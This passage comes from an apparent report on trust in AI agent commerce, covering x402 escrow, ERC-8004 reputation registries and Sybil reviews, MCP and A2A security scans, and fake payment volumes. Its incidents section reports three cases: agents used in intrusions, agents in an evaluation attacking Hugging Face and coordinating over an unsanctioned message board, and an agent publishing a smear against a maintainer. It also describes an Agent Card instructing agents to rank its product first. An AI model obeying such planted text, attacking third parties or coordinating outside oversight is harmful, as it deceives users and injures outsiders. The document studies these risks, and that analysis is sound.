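x402 also illustrates how far practice can differ from a specification. In March 2026 another participant in the same review pointed out that facilitators were supposed to simulate each transfer before submitting it, and that none did. Developers were already working on a fix. By November, Coinbase had withdrawn its server software's support for a scheme that combines many small payments, because the software could accept a buyer's payment without paying the seller. Neither fault is visible in the specification itself.

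Companies have continued to support x402. Coinbase gave it to the x402 Foundation, which began full operation under the Linux Foundation on 14 July with 40 members (Linux Foundation, 2026). PayPal gained a seat on the x402 Foundation's governing board in November (EconoTimes, *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation*, 2026).

| | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol | x402, "exact" scheme |
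|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | User signs the purchase, or signs limits for the agent | User selects and confirms the purchase in the assistant | Agent's wallet signs a transfer |
| What the seller receives | A Checkout Mandate and a payment credential | A single-use token with a maximum charge | A signed authorization for a fixed sum |
| Can the buyer reverse payment? | Depends on the payment method | By card dispute | No |
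| Likely loser if the agent picks the wrong report | User, if the purchase was within the limits | User, if he or she confirmed it | User |
| Likely loser if nothing arrives | Depends on the payment method | Seller, if a dispute succeeds | User |

In the terms of the 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues, these standards mostly commit the buyer. An x402 transfer is a hard commitment to pay, and a mandate makes it difficult for the buyer to deny having agreed. In the report trade, however, the buyer needed a commitment from the seller.

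### An escrow option for x402

A1igator, a developer who works on the refund project x402r, submitted the specification for authCapture on 3 March 2026, and x402's maintainers accepted it on 13 May. authCapture adapts a routine from card payments, in which a shop reserves the customer's money when it takes an order and collects it later. Shopify, which helped design the underlying escrow system, says blockchain payments had lacked this capability.

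Under *Scheme: authCapture*, the buyer's $7 goes into a smart contract, and the seller sends the report. An account or program called the "captureAuthorizer" then either releases the money to the seller or returns it to the buyer. If it has done neither by a deadline, the buyer can take the money back. After release, the authorizer can still order a refund until a second deadline. This arrangement is a commitment device in the sense of the 2020 agenda.

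The outcome depends on who controls the authorizer. The seller's payment request names it, and the buyer's agent can only accept or decline. If the authorizer is a program that the seller wrote, the seller can send a blank file, release the $7 to itself and refuse every refund. If the buyer controls it, the buyer can read a good report and still cancel the payment, leaving the seller $4 out of pocket. The seller also loses the $4 if a neutral authorizer never responds, because the money returns to the buyer by default.

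The scheme also has a faster mode that pays the seller immediately and allows refunds later. A reviewer asked where the refund would come from once the money was in the seller's wallet. A1igator answered that a marketplace might guarantee the refund, or sellers might pay it from their own funds or from a bond (a deposit they would lose for misconduct). The scheme does not require any of these.

The same reviewer objected that a buyer would know the authorizer's address but not how to claim a refund from it, and proposed giving the job to the facilitator. A1igator replied that this would place too much trust in a service meant only to pass payments along, and would exclude independent arbiters. Whoever builds on the scheme was still left to choose who decides disputes. Five days after the scheme was accepted, *docs(specs): update auth-capture evm spec* (avidreder, 2026) proposed spelling out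 the operations for releasing, cancelling and refunding payments. That revision was still a draft.

The escrow scheme, authCapture, has a specification, and its developers report successful tests, but there is little sign of wide use. Two months after the scheme was accepted, Coinbase's *FAQ* still described escrow as something a "future spec could add". By late November 2026, Coinbase's buyer software could make authCapture payments by default, but Coinbase did not list authCapture among the schemes its facilitator supports. A buyer with that software would need to find a seller who uses escrow through another facilitator. x402r offers a more complete arrangement, with refund periods and arbiters, but the buyer and seller must both adopt it.

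### Who reports that the work is done

A smart contract needs someone to tell it whether the report is good enough to pay for, and that person or program can make mistakes. The earlier condition for honest escrow, that the holder must catch at least 57% of worthless files, assumed that it never rejects a good one. Suppose it rejects a worthless file with probability q and a good report with probability f. An honest seller earns 7(1 − f) − 4 dollars on average, and a seller of worthless files earns 7(1 − q). Honesty pays if

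7(1 − f) − 4 ≥ 7(1 − q), that is, if q − f ≥ 4/7.

An arbiter that rejects 80% of bad reports and 30% of good ones is usually right, but the 50-point difference is too small to deter cheating. A bond can make up for this. If the seller loses another $2 whenever the arbiter rejects its work, an honest seller earns 30 cents on average and a cheat loses 20 cents. But too large a bond would drive honest sellers out of the market. With a $15 bond and the same arbiter, they would lose an average of $3.60 per sale.

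Cryptography can replace the arbiter for some conditions. Coinbase's FAQ mentions hashed time-locked contracts, which release money only to someone who reveals a secret number before a deadline. The seller could encrypt the report and use the decryption key as the secret, so the seller gets paid exactly when the buyer receives the key. But the buyer still can't tell before paying whether the encrypted file contains a good report or 5,000 characters of nonsense.

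Some developers let the buyer judge the quality of what it received. In the sample code of kamiyo-ai's *x402resolve*, a software project, the buyer's agent scores the data and disputes the payment if the score is below 80, which triggers a refund. A buyer could therefore get free reports by scoring every one below 80. An honest seller would lose $4 on each report and would soon stop selling to strangers.

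An independent arbitrator doesn't share either side's temptations but has to be paid. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a procedure for disputes between agents, and has a second version dated 4 September. In the April version, an agent can raise an alert by itself, but only its principal can file a binding dispute, which requires a fee. The arbitrator then signs a ruling that directs the escrow holder to release, refund or split the money. The proposal would add an "Arbitration Mandate" to AP2's existing mandates. The fee should discourage false complaints, but it also means that small losses aren't worth pursuing. A buyer with a 70% chance of recovering $7 would lose money on average by paying more than $4.90 to file.

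Stone's proposal is an individual's draft with no formal standing at the IETF, as are two May 2026 proposals on x402's records. Hopley (2026), in *x402-refund-receipt*, suggests a common format for recording full, partial and rejected refunds. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026) would define the stages of a payment, because x402's core messages cover a single exchange and not what happens before or after it. Both would make disputes easier to document, but neither provides a way to decide them.

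Smaller payments reduce the need for one. MPP is another agent payment protocol, and its *Refunds* describes how a buyer can reserve a deposit, release it request by request, and get back any unclaimed money at the end. The seller could then deliver the $7 report as seven chapters at $1 each. A seller who cheats on the first chapter gains $1 but gives up the $3 it would have earned from an honest sale. The seller could still gain by cheating on the last chapter, but the buyer would lose only $1. This works for goods that are useful in parts, such as data lookups, but works poorly for a report whose conclusions are all in the last chapter.

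Assurance contracts, in which each person's pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge too, avoid part of the problem in another way. Crowdfunding sites use them. Ten buyers who want to share the report could each put 70 cents into an escrow that pays the seller if all ten payments arrive by Friday and otherwise returns the money. A smart contract can count payments on its own blockchain, so it needs no outside information to check this condition. None of the three payment standards defines a shared pledge of this kind, although authCapture lets a developer write a program that acts as the authorizer for all ten payments. Once the seller has the full $7, the buyers still depend on the seller's honesty or on someone who can judge the report.

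## Whether the public reputation records can be trusted

A buyer who can't judge a report before paying for it could ask how the seller treated earlier customers. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone publish and read ratings of sellers. Of the new standards, it comes closest to the reputation system that Dafoe and colleagues wanted in 2020. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* (August 2025) as an addition to A2A, which they say "assumes trust" between the two agents. Its first parts went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

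### Three registries

ERC-8004 defines three registries, each a smart contract that anyone can read:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it. The token can point to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its addresses, such as that of its A2A Agent Card.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients.
- The validation registry would store verdicts from independent checkers on particular pieces of work.

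A feedback record identifies the agent and the reviewer's blockchain address. It contains a number and up to two short tags for what the number measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with details, including the A2A task and a proof of payment. A buyer who paid $7 for a blank file could post a 0 with the tag "quality" and attach the x402 receipt. The buyer can later revoke the record, which marks it as revoked but doesn't delete it. Anyone can add a response, so the seller could show that it gave a refund.

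The contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from operators the owner has authorized, but it doesn't check whether other reviewers ever bought anything. It recognizes owners and operators only by their addresses, and a new address is free, so an owner can send a few cents to a second address and rate the agent from there. An owner with a hundred such addresses can look like a hundred customers, which is known as a Sybil attack.

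Earlier drafts had another safeguard. De Rossi and colleagues wanted the seller's agent to authorize a client's feedback when it accepted a task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version now in use has neither rule. Authorization would have stopped strangers from smearing a seller, but a dishonest seller could have taken the $7 without authorizing the buyer's review and authorized reviews from as many fake customers as it liked.

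The reputation registry also has no official score. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, reports that participants in the public discussion argued that a single score would encourage gaming and monopoly. The designers left scoring, and most of the defence against Sybil identities, to outside services that they expected others to build.

### Agents without addresses

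Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation entry on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
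| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of those records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents seem to be little more than entries in a list. On Ethereum, 53% did not point to any registration file, so buyers could not contact them through the registry. The study's abstract calls the services of the 3%, 4% and 15% "live", but the count includes any valid file that declares a service, whether or not the service responds, so the number of working agents is probably lower.

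Some of the empty entries have innocent explanations. For example, the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Other entries look mass-produced, such as the 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, that share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that registrations have since passed 550,000, so the percentages from May may no longer hold.

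On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file when the study ended. At least 98.7% of the reputation records on each blockchain contained neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an example from February, in which a reviewer gave a score of 100 for "privacy" with a comment that mostly praises ERC-8004 itself and doesn't mention buying anything. In June, another reviewer gave an agent 82 for "accuracy" after reading its registration and Agent Card and checking that it responded, also without mentioning a purchase (Quicknode, 2026).

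The numbers also measure different things. Some reviewers who used the tag "review" scored from 0 to 5, and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 732 records reported an agent's revenue. Averaging a rating of 80 with revenue of $1,600 gives 840, which doesn't help a buyer predict whether the seller will deliver.

### How the study found false reviewers

An address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to post a review, and the public ledger shows which address first sent it that currency. Xiong and colleagues treated reviewers first funded by the same address as members of a possible coordinated group. They traced these links back through several steps and across all three blockchains.

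Unrelated people can share a funder too. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from the same few addresses. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no step that excludes exchanges. Tracing funding back several steps makes this problem worse, because the funding of many unrelated accounts probably leads back to an exchange. A platform that gives each new agent a little money would also make unrelated agents share a funder.

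Excluding smart contracts as funders can make the test miss real coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses did nothing afterwards. This is among the clearest signs of coordination in the study. Excluding exchanges as well would protect their customers from false accusations, but would also let an attacker hide by funding each false reviewer from an exchange.

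The share of agents left without feedback is especially sensitive to wrongly flagged reviewers, because one genuine review is enough to remove an agent from that group. Suppose an agent has four reviews from four flagged reviewers, and one flag in ten is wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of the reviews is genuine. The 86.8% figure for Base could therefore be much too high even if most flags are right.

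The result for records on BNB Smart Chain is more robust. Twenty reviewers linked by a single funder posted 21,863 records, about three quarters of that blockchain's total, including 6,295 in one day. They rated only 312 agents, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. This may have been a clumsy automated test rather than fraud, but a buyer would learn nothing from the scores either way.

Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had made payments, a test that doesn't depend on shared funding. During the study period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no digital-dollar payment of the kind x402 uses, and these reviewers posted 94.9% of the records. Some may have paid another way or used a free service, but even if every Sybil flag were wrong, the ratings would be weak evidence about how sellers treat paying customers.

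The few records with a proof of payment are harder to interpret. There are 770 on Base, and 713 of them came from flagged reviewers. Yet 669 of the 770 cite an identifier that matches a real transfer, in all but one case into the escrow account of Virtuals, a platform where agents sell services. So at least 612 of the records from flagged reviewers cite a real payment. Sellers may have paid themselves to create false customers, reviewers may have cited other people's payments, or some flagged reviewers may be real customers who share a source of funds.

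Some of the flagged reviews hurt the agents they rated. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged reviews lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if owners were promoting their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the median score by about 9 points. Sellers don't usually pay for reviews that hurt them, so many of these reviewers probably had another aim, such as harming competitors or creating activity in the hope of a reward.

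### What it costs to repair a bad record

A seller who sends a blank file instead of the $7 report saves $4, enough to pay for 72 ratings on Ethereum or almost 1,500 on Base. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how many false ratings the seller needs.

Suppose buyers trust any seller with an average of at least 90, the threshold that Xiong and colleagues use, and ignore scores outside the range from 0 to 100. A seller with n ratings and an average of m, below 90, then needs

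n(90 − m)/(100 − 90)

false ratings of 100 to reach the threshold. A new seller who cheats one buyer and gets a 0 needs nine. They cost about 50 cents on Ethereum and 2.4 cents on Base, so the seller keeps nearly all of the $4. Cheating would stop paying only if each rating cost at least 44 cents. Honest buyers would have to pay this price too, and few would probably do so, since a review mainly helps other people.

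On each of the three blockchains, most agents have few ratings, so the median rated agent could reach an average of 90 with a single extra rating of 100.

If buyers don't discard extreme values, a single rating can also ruin a seller's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Posting such a rating on Base costs less than a cent, and someone who never bought a report could demand $5 from its seller for not posting one. Dafoe and colleagues warned about this kind of coercion.

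Xiong and colleagues recommend tying every review to a payment that the contract can verify. This would stop strangers from posting reviews for the price of a transaction fee, but it wouldn't stop a seller from buying its own reports, since the $7 would only move between its own addresses. If a marketplace took 5% of each sale, nine false purchases would cost $3.15, less than the $4 saved. The marketplace would have to take more than about 6.3% to make this unprofitable. They also recommend a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them, which requires someone to judge the dispute.

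Someone who plans to cheat can buy a good reputation instead of faking one because, as Singh points out, an ERC-8004 identity can be sold and its reputation goes with it. The owner of a good record still has a reason to protect it, since cheating would lower its resale price. But a customer who reads the record may be learning about the previous owner. An agent's owner can also leave a bad record behind by moving to another blockchain, because ratings stay on the one where reviewers posted them. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two scores.

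So far there may be little money to steal. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute at least one x402 payment, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the average was $16.74, not counting payments through escrow. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether false ratings had cost anyone money.

### Are raw averages the right target?

ERC-8004's designers never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. The later draft on Ethereum's site warns that averages not filtered by reviewer are "subject to Sybil/spam attacks" and describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format. The current contract calculates an average only from reviewers the caller names. Singh likewise says the standard should be judged by whether it offers a public, shared format, not by whether anyone can fake a reputation.

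Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team and revised the paper in response. They accept that the openness is deliberate but argue that the intended defences don't yet make up for it. The expected systems for judging reviewers don't exist. Filtering by tag doesn't make scores comparable when people use one tag for several scales. Outside scoring services have to start from the same unverified records. One such service, Helixa, ignores the raw average and calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but this protects only buyers who use it.

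The designers' reply does address the cheapest attack. A buyer that counts only five reviewers it already trusts is unaffected by 10,000 false ones. But De Rossi and colleagues proposed the standard for agents that have no prior relationship, and such a buyer may not know any of the reviewers. It could look for reviewers whom other agents vouch for, but *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis, found that agents rarely rate one another and that the resulting network is sparse.

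ERC-8004 specifies a reputation system, and people post ratings, but it isn't clear how often agents consult them before buying. Singh says "real systems" already read the registries, but doesn't name any or say what they do with the ratings. If nobody reads the ratings, a seller has no reason to protect its record, even if every rating is true.

### The missing third registry

Validation could provide an independent check of the work itself, which ratings lack. In the drafts, the seller's agent names a validator and points it to the work, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100. A validator might repeat the computation, after putting down a deposit that it could lose if it lies. It might instead check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, or evidence from secure hardware about which program ran.

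These methods suit calculations better than market reports. They can show that the seller ran the program it promised, but a model that invents sales figures could pass all of these checks. The drafts would also allow a trusted judge, who could read the report, to act as validator. But the seller's side chooses the validator and could pick a friendly one, just as a seller can name its own authorizer in x402's escrow scheme.

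None of this was available on the main blockchains during the study. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), updated on 26 April, listed the validation registry as pending there and running only on test networks. On 9 September, Singh reported that the registry was still not in the official release and that its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with secure hardware specialists.

Other developers are building substitutes. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread, a two-person team describes AgentBond, in which an agent deposits its own money before it accepts work. If the agent fails, the client receives the deposit. Three reviewers settle disagreements by majority vote. Another team describes a service that narrows a disputed computation to a single step, checks that step and takes the loser's deposit. Both posts point to contracts on test networks, so they show that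 developers can build such systems but don't show that agents use them.

### Limiting what false identities can take

AgentValve, the design by Zhang and colleagues, replaces ratings with limits on how much money participants are willing to risk on one another. It allows a payment only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller. It doesn't try to detect false identities.

Suppose two honest participants each trust a dishonest seller with up to $10. The seller creates 10,000 false identities, each of which trusts the others with $1,000. A payment from any honest buyer still has to pass through one or both of the $10 links, so honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk with the whole group. The $20 limit allows two $7 reports at a time but not three.

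Each purchase reserves $7 of trust along the route. That trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied or has no opinion, and is permanently lost if the buyer complains. A seller who cheats everyone can therefore take no more than $20, unless honest participants extend more trust to the seller. Creating new names doesn't raise this limit, even though nobody has to prove who they are.

Dishonest buyers could complain about good reports to destroy honest participants' trust in one another. In AgentValve, they gain a route for such complaints only by first buying from honest sellers and reviewing them favourably. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no route has more than H links, each dollar spent this way can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest participants. With a limit of four links, a $7 purchase could destroy up to $21 of trust.

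The researchers tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with simulated payments and up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk stayed within the limit. Attacks designed to destroy trust reached but did not exceed the predicted maximum. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is at most 3% of a $7 purchase but could exceed the price of a $0.10 data lookup.

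This is good evidence that the program enforces the limits, but it doesn't show whether real owners would set them wisely. A patient seller could deliver good reports until many buyers trusted it, then cheat them all at once. The buyers would lose no more than they had trusted the seller with, but by then that might be a large amount.

AgentValve also assumes a set of honest participants, called trust roots, who extend the first trust to others. A new seller can pay a fee to get its first link from a root, but the fee could keep out honest sellers with little to sell. Whoever chooses the roots gets some of the central control that ERC-8004's designers wanted to avoid.

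### Ratings on private marketplaces

A company that runs its own marketplace may avoid the weaknesses of ERC-8004's ratings. It can accept reviews only from customers whose payments it processed, look for accounts that share a card or device, and delete false reviews. Evidence from trade between people suggests that restricting reviews to customers helps. In a 2014 paper, Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who had booked a room could. Hotels close to a competitor had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, a sign that rivals had written some of them.

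Ratings can also affect what sellers earn. In an experiment on eBay published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established seller of vintage postcards offer matching lots under its own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for lots sold under the established name. That gives a seller a reason to protect its reputation, although an agent comparing thousands of offers may weigh a seller's record differently than these buyers did.

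A private marketplace has its own reasons to tolerate false praise, since it may earn a commission on the resulting sales, and outsiders are much less likely to notice it. Xiong and colleagues could cast doubt on the reviewers on Base only because the ratings and the money behind them are public. Researchers would probably need a company's permission to count any false reviewers on its own agent marketplace.

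## What audits and incident reports show about deployed agents

Outsiders can rarely see how a company uses its agents, but some of the activity leaves public traces. A server on the open internet answers anyone who contacts it, and a blockchain publicly records every payment. Since late 2025, security companies and academics have used these traces to count MCP servers, A2A agents and x402 payments. The counts are good evidence of use and fair evidence of security, but they can't show whether sellers keep their promises.

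### MCP servers that anyone can reach

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP. They sent a test message to each of 28,715 candidates, and 7,973 answered as MCP servers. Of these, 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 30% used OAuth tokens, and 29% required a fixed key, which works like a password.

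An open server can be harmless. A weather service may need no login, and most of the open servers that the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail. Every one had at least one flaw, and many of the 325 flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. This result may not hold for all OAuth servers, because the 119 make up only 5% of those in the study. The researchers tested only servers that let new apps register automatically, and 97% of those tested had flaws in that feature. They also had to leave out 316 servers whose owners restricted access too strictly for testing, and those may well be the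 best protected.

The number of public MCP servers has grown, but nobody knows exactly how fast. According to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025), the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization controls in December 2025. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 public services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Much of that increase probably came from servers that already existed, because Censys had started scanning only on 24 April.

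Censys listed the tools on each server without running them. It classified 687 services as offering control over a computer by matching tool names, but only about 90 had a tool with a name as plain as "run_command". One server that seemed to publish a company's secret keys was most likely a decoy or a test. Only nine services appeared to process payments, although 356 handled shop catalogs, baskets or orders.

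In the Censys data, 89% of services reported the March 2025 version of MCP and fewer than 2% reported a later one. But an MCP server normally replies in whichever version the client proposes, so these figures may partly reflect the version Censys used in its scan. They may therefore understate how many public servers had adopted the stricter authorization rules of June and November 2025.

Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, went further in *Exposed by Design* and tried to trigger flaws in running servers. The paper reports that 92% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but servers without OAuth may still require another form of authentication. In the sample that Zhou and colleagues collected, 70% of servers lacked OAuth, and about two in five of those required a key.

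Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* covers source code, some of which may never have run on a public server. An AI system searched more than 19,000 projects for flaws, but only 4.1% of the flaws it reported were exploitable. Audits that rely on automated alerts alone may therefore overstate how many exploitable flaws exist.

| Source | Date | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 41% required no authentication |
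| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 119 servers with OAuth | All had at least one login flaw |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 public services | 687 seemed to offer control of a computer |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 servers, out of 640 confirmed | 68 flaws serious enough to report |
| Trend Micro | No date given | Code of more than 19,000 projects | An estimated 3.1% to 8.6% had exploitable flaws |

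Padilla also found that 42% of the 464 servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, but free hosting that shuts down idle programs could also explain the disappearances. A server that caused harm may be gone before anyone investigates.

None of these scans covers servers inside company networks or on users' own computers, where Censys says MCP servers generally belong. Strangers can't easily reach those servers, so the public figures probably overstate the share of all MCP servers that are open to attack. Scans also don't show how often agents use a server or for what.

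### The few public A2A agents

A2A is much harder to find in public. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for Agent Cards on 36.1 million web domains from a March 2026 web index. They found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

The true number is probably higher. The researchers seem to have checked only each site's main domain, so they would have missed agents on subdomains. They also accepted only cards with every field that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude many older cards. Companies may also use A2A mostly in private. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 30 prominent agents supported A2A, all of them products for businesses, while 20 supported MCP.

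Two reviewers read all 310 cards and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction that its product "should be the top recommendation" whenever an agent recommended cryptocurrency tools. The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, not how the agents behave.

Automatic screening catches most bad cards but can also shut out honest sellers. GPT-5.5, the model that agreed best with the reviewers, flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless cards.

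Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do not report how many public A2A agents require a login. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*, a second-hand account, says that Trend Micro's researchers had found 285 agents by December 2025 and that none used any authentication. That is plausible, since an Agent Card doesn't have to list a login method. If the data collector's agent in the earlier case of the 40 false orders accepts work without a login, its logs may not show that the seller's agent sent the job.

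### What 137 million x402 payments amount to

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. These payments were worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. They also counted, less precisely, up to 49.5 million payments worth $9 million on another blockchain, Solana.

Such numbers are easy to inflate because facilitators pay the blockchain fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all the payments on Base. Someone who wants a service to look popular, or hopes for a reward tied to activity, can send money between their own wallets millions of times for almost nothing.

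Ling and colleagues looked for this by tracing who had funded each wallet and where the money went after each payment. They checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets it came from. They did not treat automatic, frequent or identical payments as suspicious on their own, because a real agent that buys data at a fixed price also pays that way.

| Type of payment | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
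|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group that includes the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, almost all in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. This is very strong evidence that these payments were artificial.

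The internal payments are harder to judge because, as with ERC-8004's reviewers, a shared source of funds may be innocent. One company may manage many customers' wallets, for instance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this but still describe 85% of all payments as operators paying their own addresses, which goes beyond what they showed. Their evidence is better for some individual groups. In the largest, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the account that had funded the wallets, something a real seller would have little reason to do.

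A few participants account for most payments. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every payer makes the same number of payments and 1 if a single payer makes them all. On Base it was 0.987. The two largest operators and the November self-payments together made up 65% of payments, and one facilitator handled 64%.

Genuine trade on Base was worth at most $20.3 million, a figure that assumes every internal payment came from a real customer. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from payers with no known link to the seller to services in Coinbase's public directory. Genuine trade probably exceeded that amount, because many sellers may never have listed themselves, but some of the traced payments may have gone to sellers with hidden links to their buyers.

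The directory had far more listings than active sellers. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still responded with a request for payment. The "upto" scheme, which lets a seller charge for actual use, is fully specified but had only 11 recipients, who had earned at most $1,041 between them.

The x402 payment records don't show whether buyers got what they paid for, because they would look the same if every seller had sent blank files.

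### What developers disclose about their agents

The AI Agent Index covers 30 agents as they were on 31 December 2025, from ChatGPT Agent to business products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and asked the developers for corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They ran no tests of their own. Some companies have several agents in the index, and the figures count each agent separately.

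For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the language model inside it. An agent can cause harm through its tools and permissions even if its model does well in tests.

Developers of seven agents published stable identifiers that let a website recognize the agent. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

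Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent, and sued in November 2025. Perplexity argues that assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and so need not follow the rules that websites publish for automated visitors. Amazon had the staff to recognize the agent anyway and the lawyers to object, but a small shop may never find out that a customer was an agent.

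Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others worked autonomously with no documented way to stop them, though they may have had an undocumented one. Stop controls are also available only to the agent's user. The shop that received 40 false orders could block an account or refuse to ship, but it couldn't stop the data collector's agent from placing false orders at another shop.

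### Three incidents

The buyer of the $7 report knows whom it paid, but the victims in three well-documented incidents had not hired the agent that harmed them, and two of them did not know who had hired it.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The attackers had connected the agent to hacking tools through MCP and broke into a small number of the targets. A target could at most detect an intrusion, but Anthropic had records linking the attacks to particular accounts. It closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and informed the authorities. These steps probably prevented further attacks but couldn't recover stolen data.

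When agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company likewise could not identify the source from its own evidence. It could repair its systems and warn the public, but it had no standard way to alert an unknown operator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in the evaluation had coordinated over an unsanctioned message board. This is strong evidence that agents can cooperate outside any standard and against other people's interests.

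A private individual has fewer options. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted under the name MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character. Shambaugh could see the agent's account but not who ran it. He could answer in public and complain to the site that hosted the account. The agent later posted an apology, but many people had already read the accusations.

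In the attacks involving Claude Code and OpenAI's agents, the company that ran the model had the best evidence. This supports the proposal by Chocron and colleagues to search model companies' logs.

These cases don't show how common such harm is. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and can look worse for disclosing them. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents, including products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outside researchers probably examine these products more than most. Some victims will blame a person or an ordinary software fault instead of the agent. Small losses, such as a missing $7, are the least likely to be recorded because hardly anyone publishes a report about them.

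### Reporting harm and undoing it

A working system for reporting security flaws existed before AI agents. A researcher tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the flaw under a shared reference number. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine such numbers. Padilla filed 68 reports through GitHub's version of the system, with 90 days allowed for repairs, and had published 19 of them. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 18 had a program for outsiders to report flaws or earn rewards for finding them.

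These programs handle software defects. A seller's agent that takes $7 and delivers nothing may be working as its owner intended, in which case the buyer has no defect to report.

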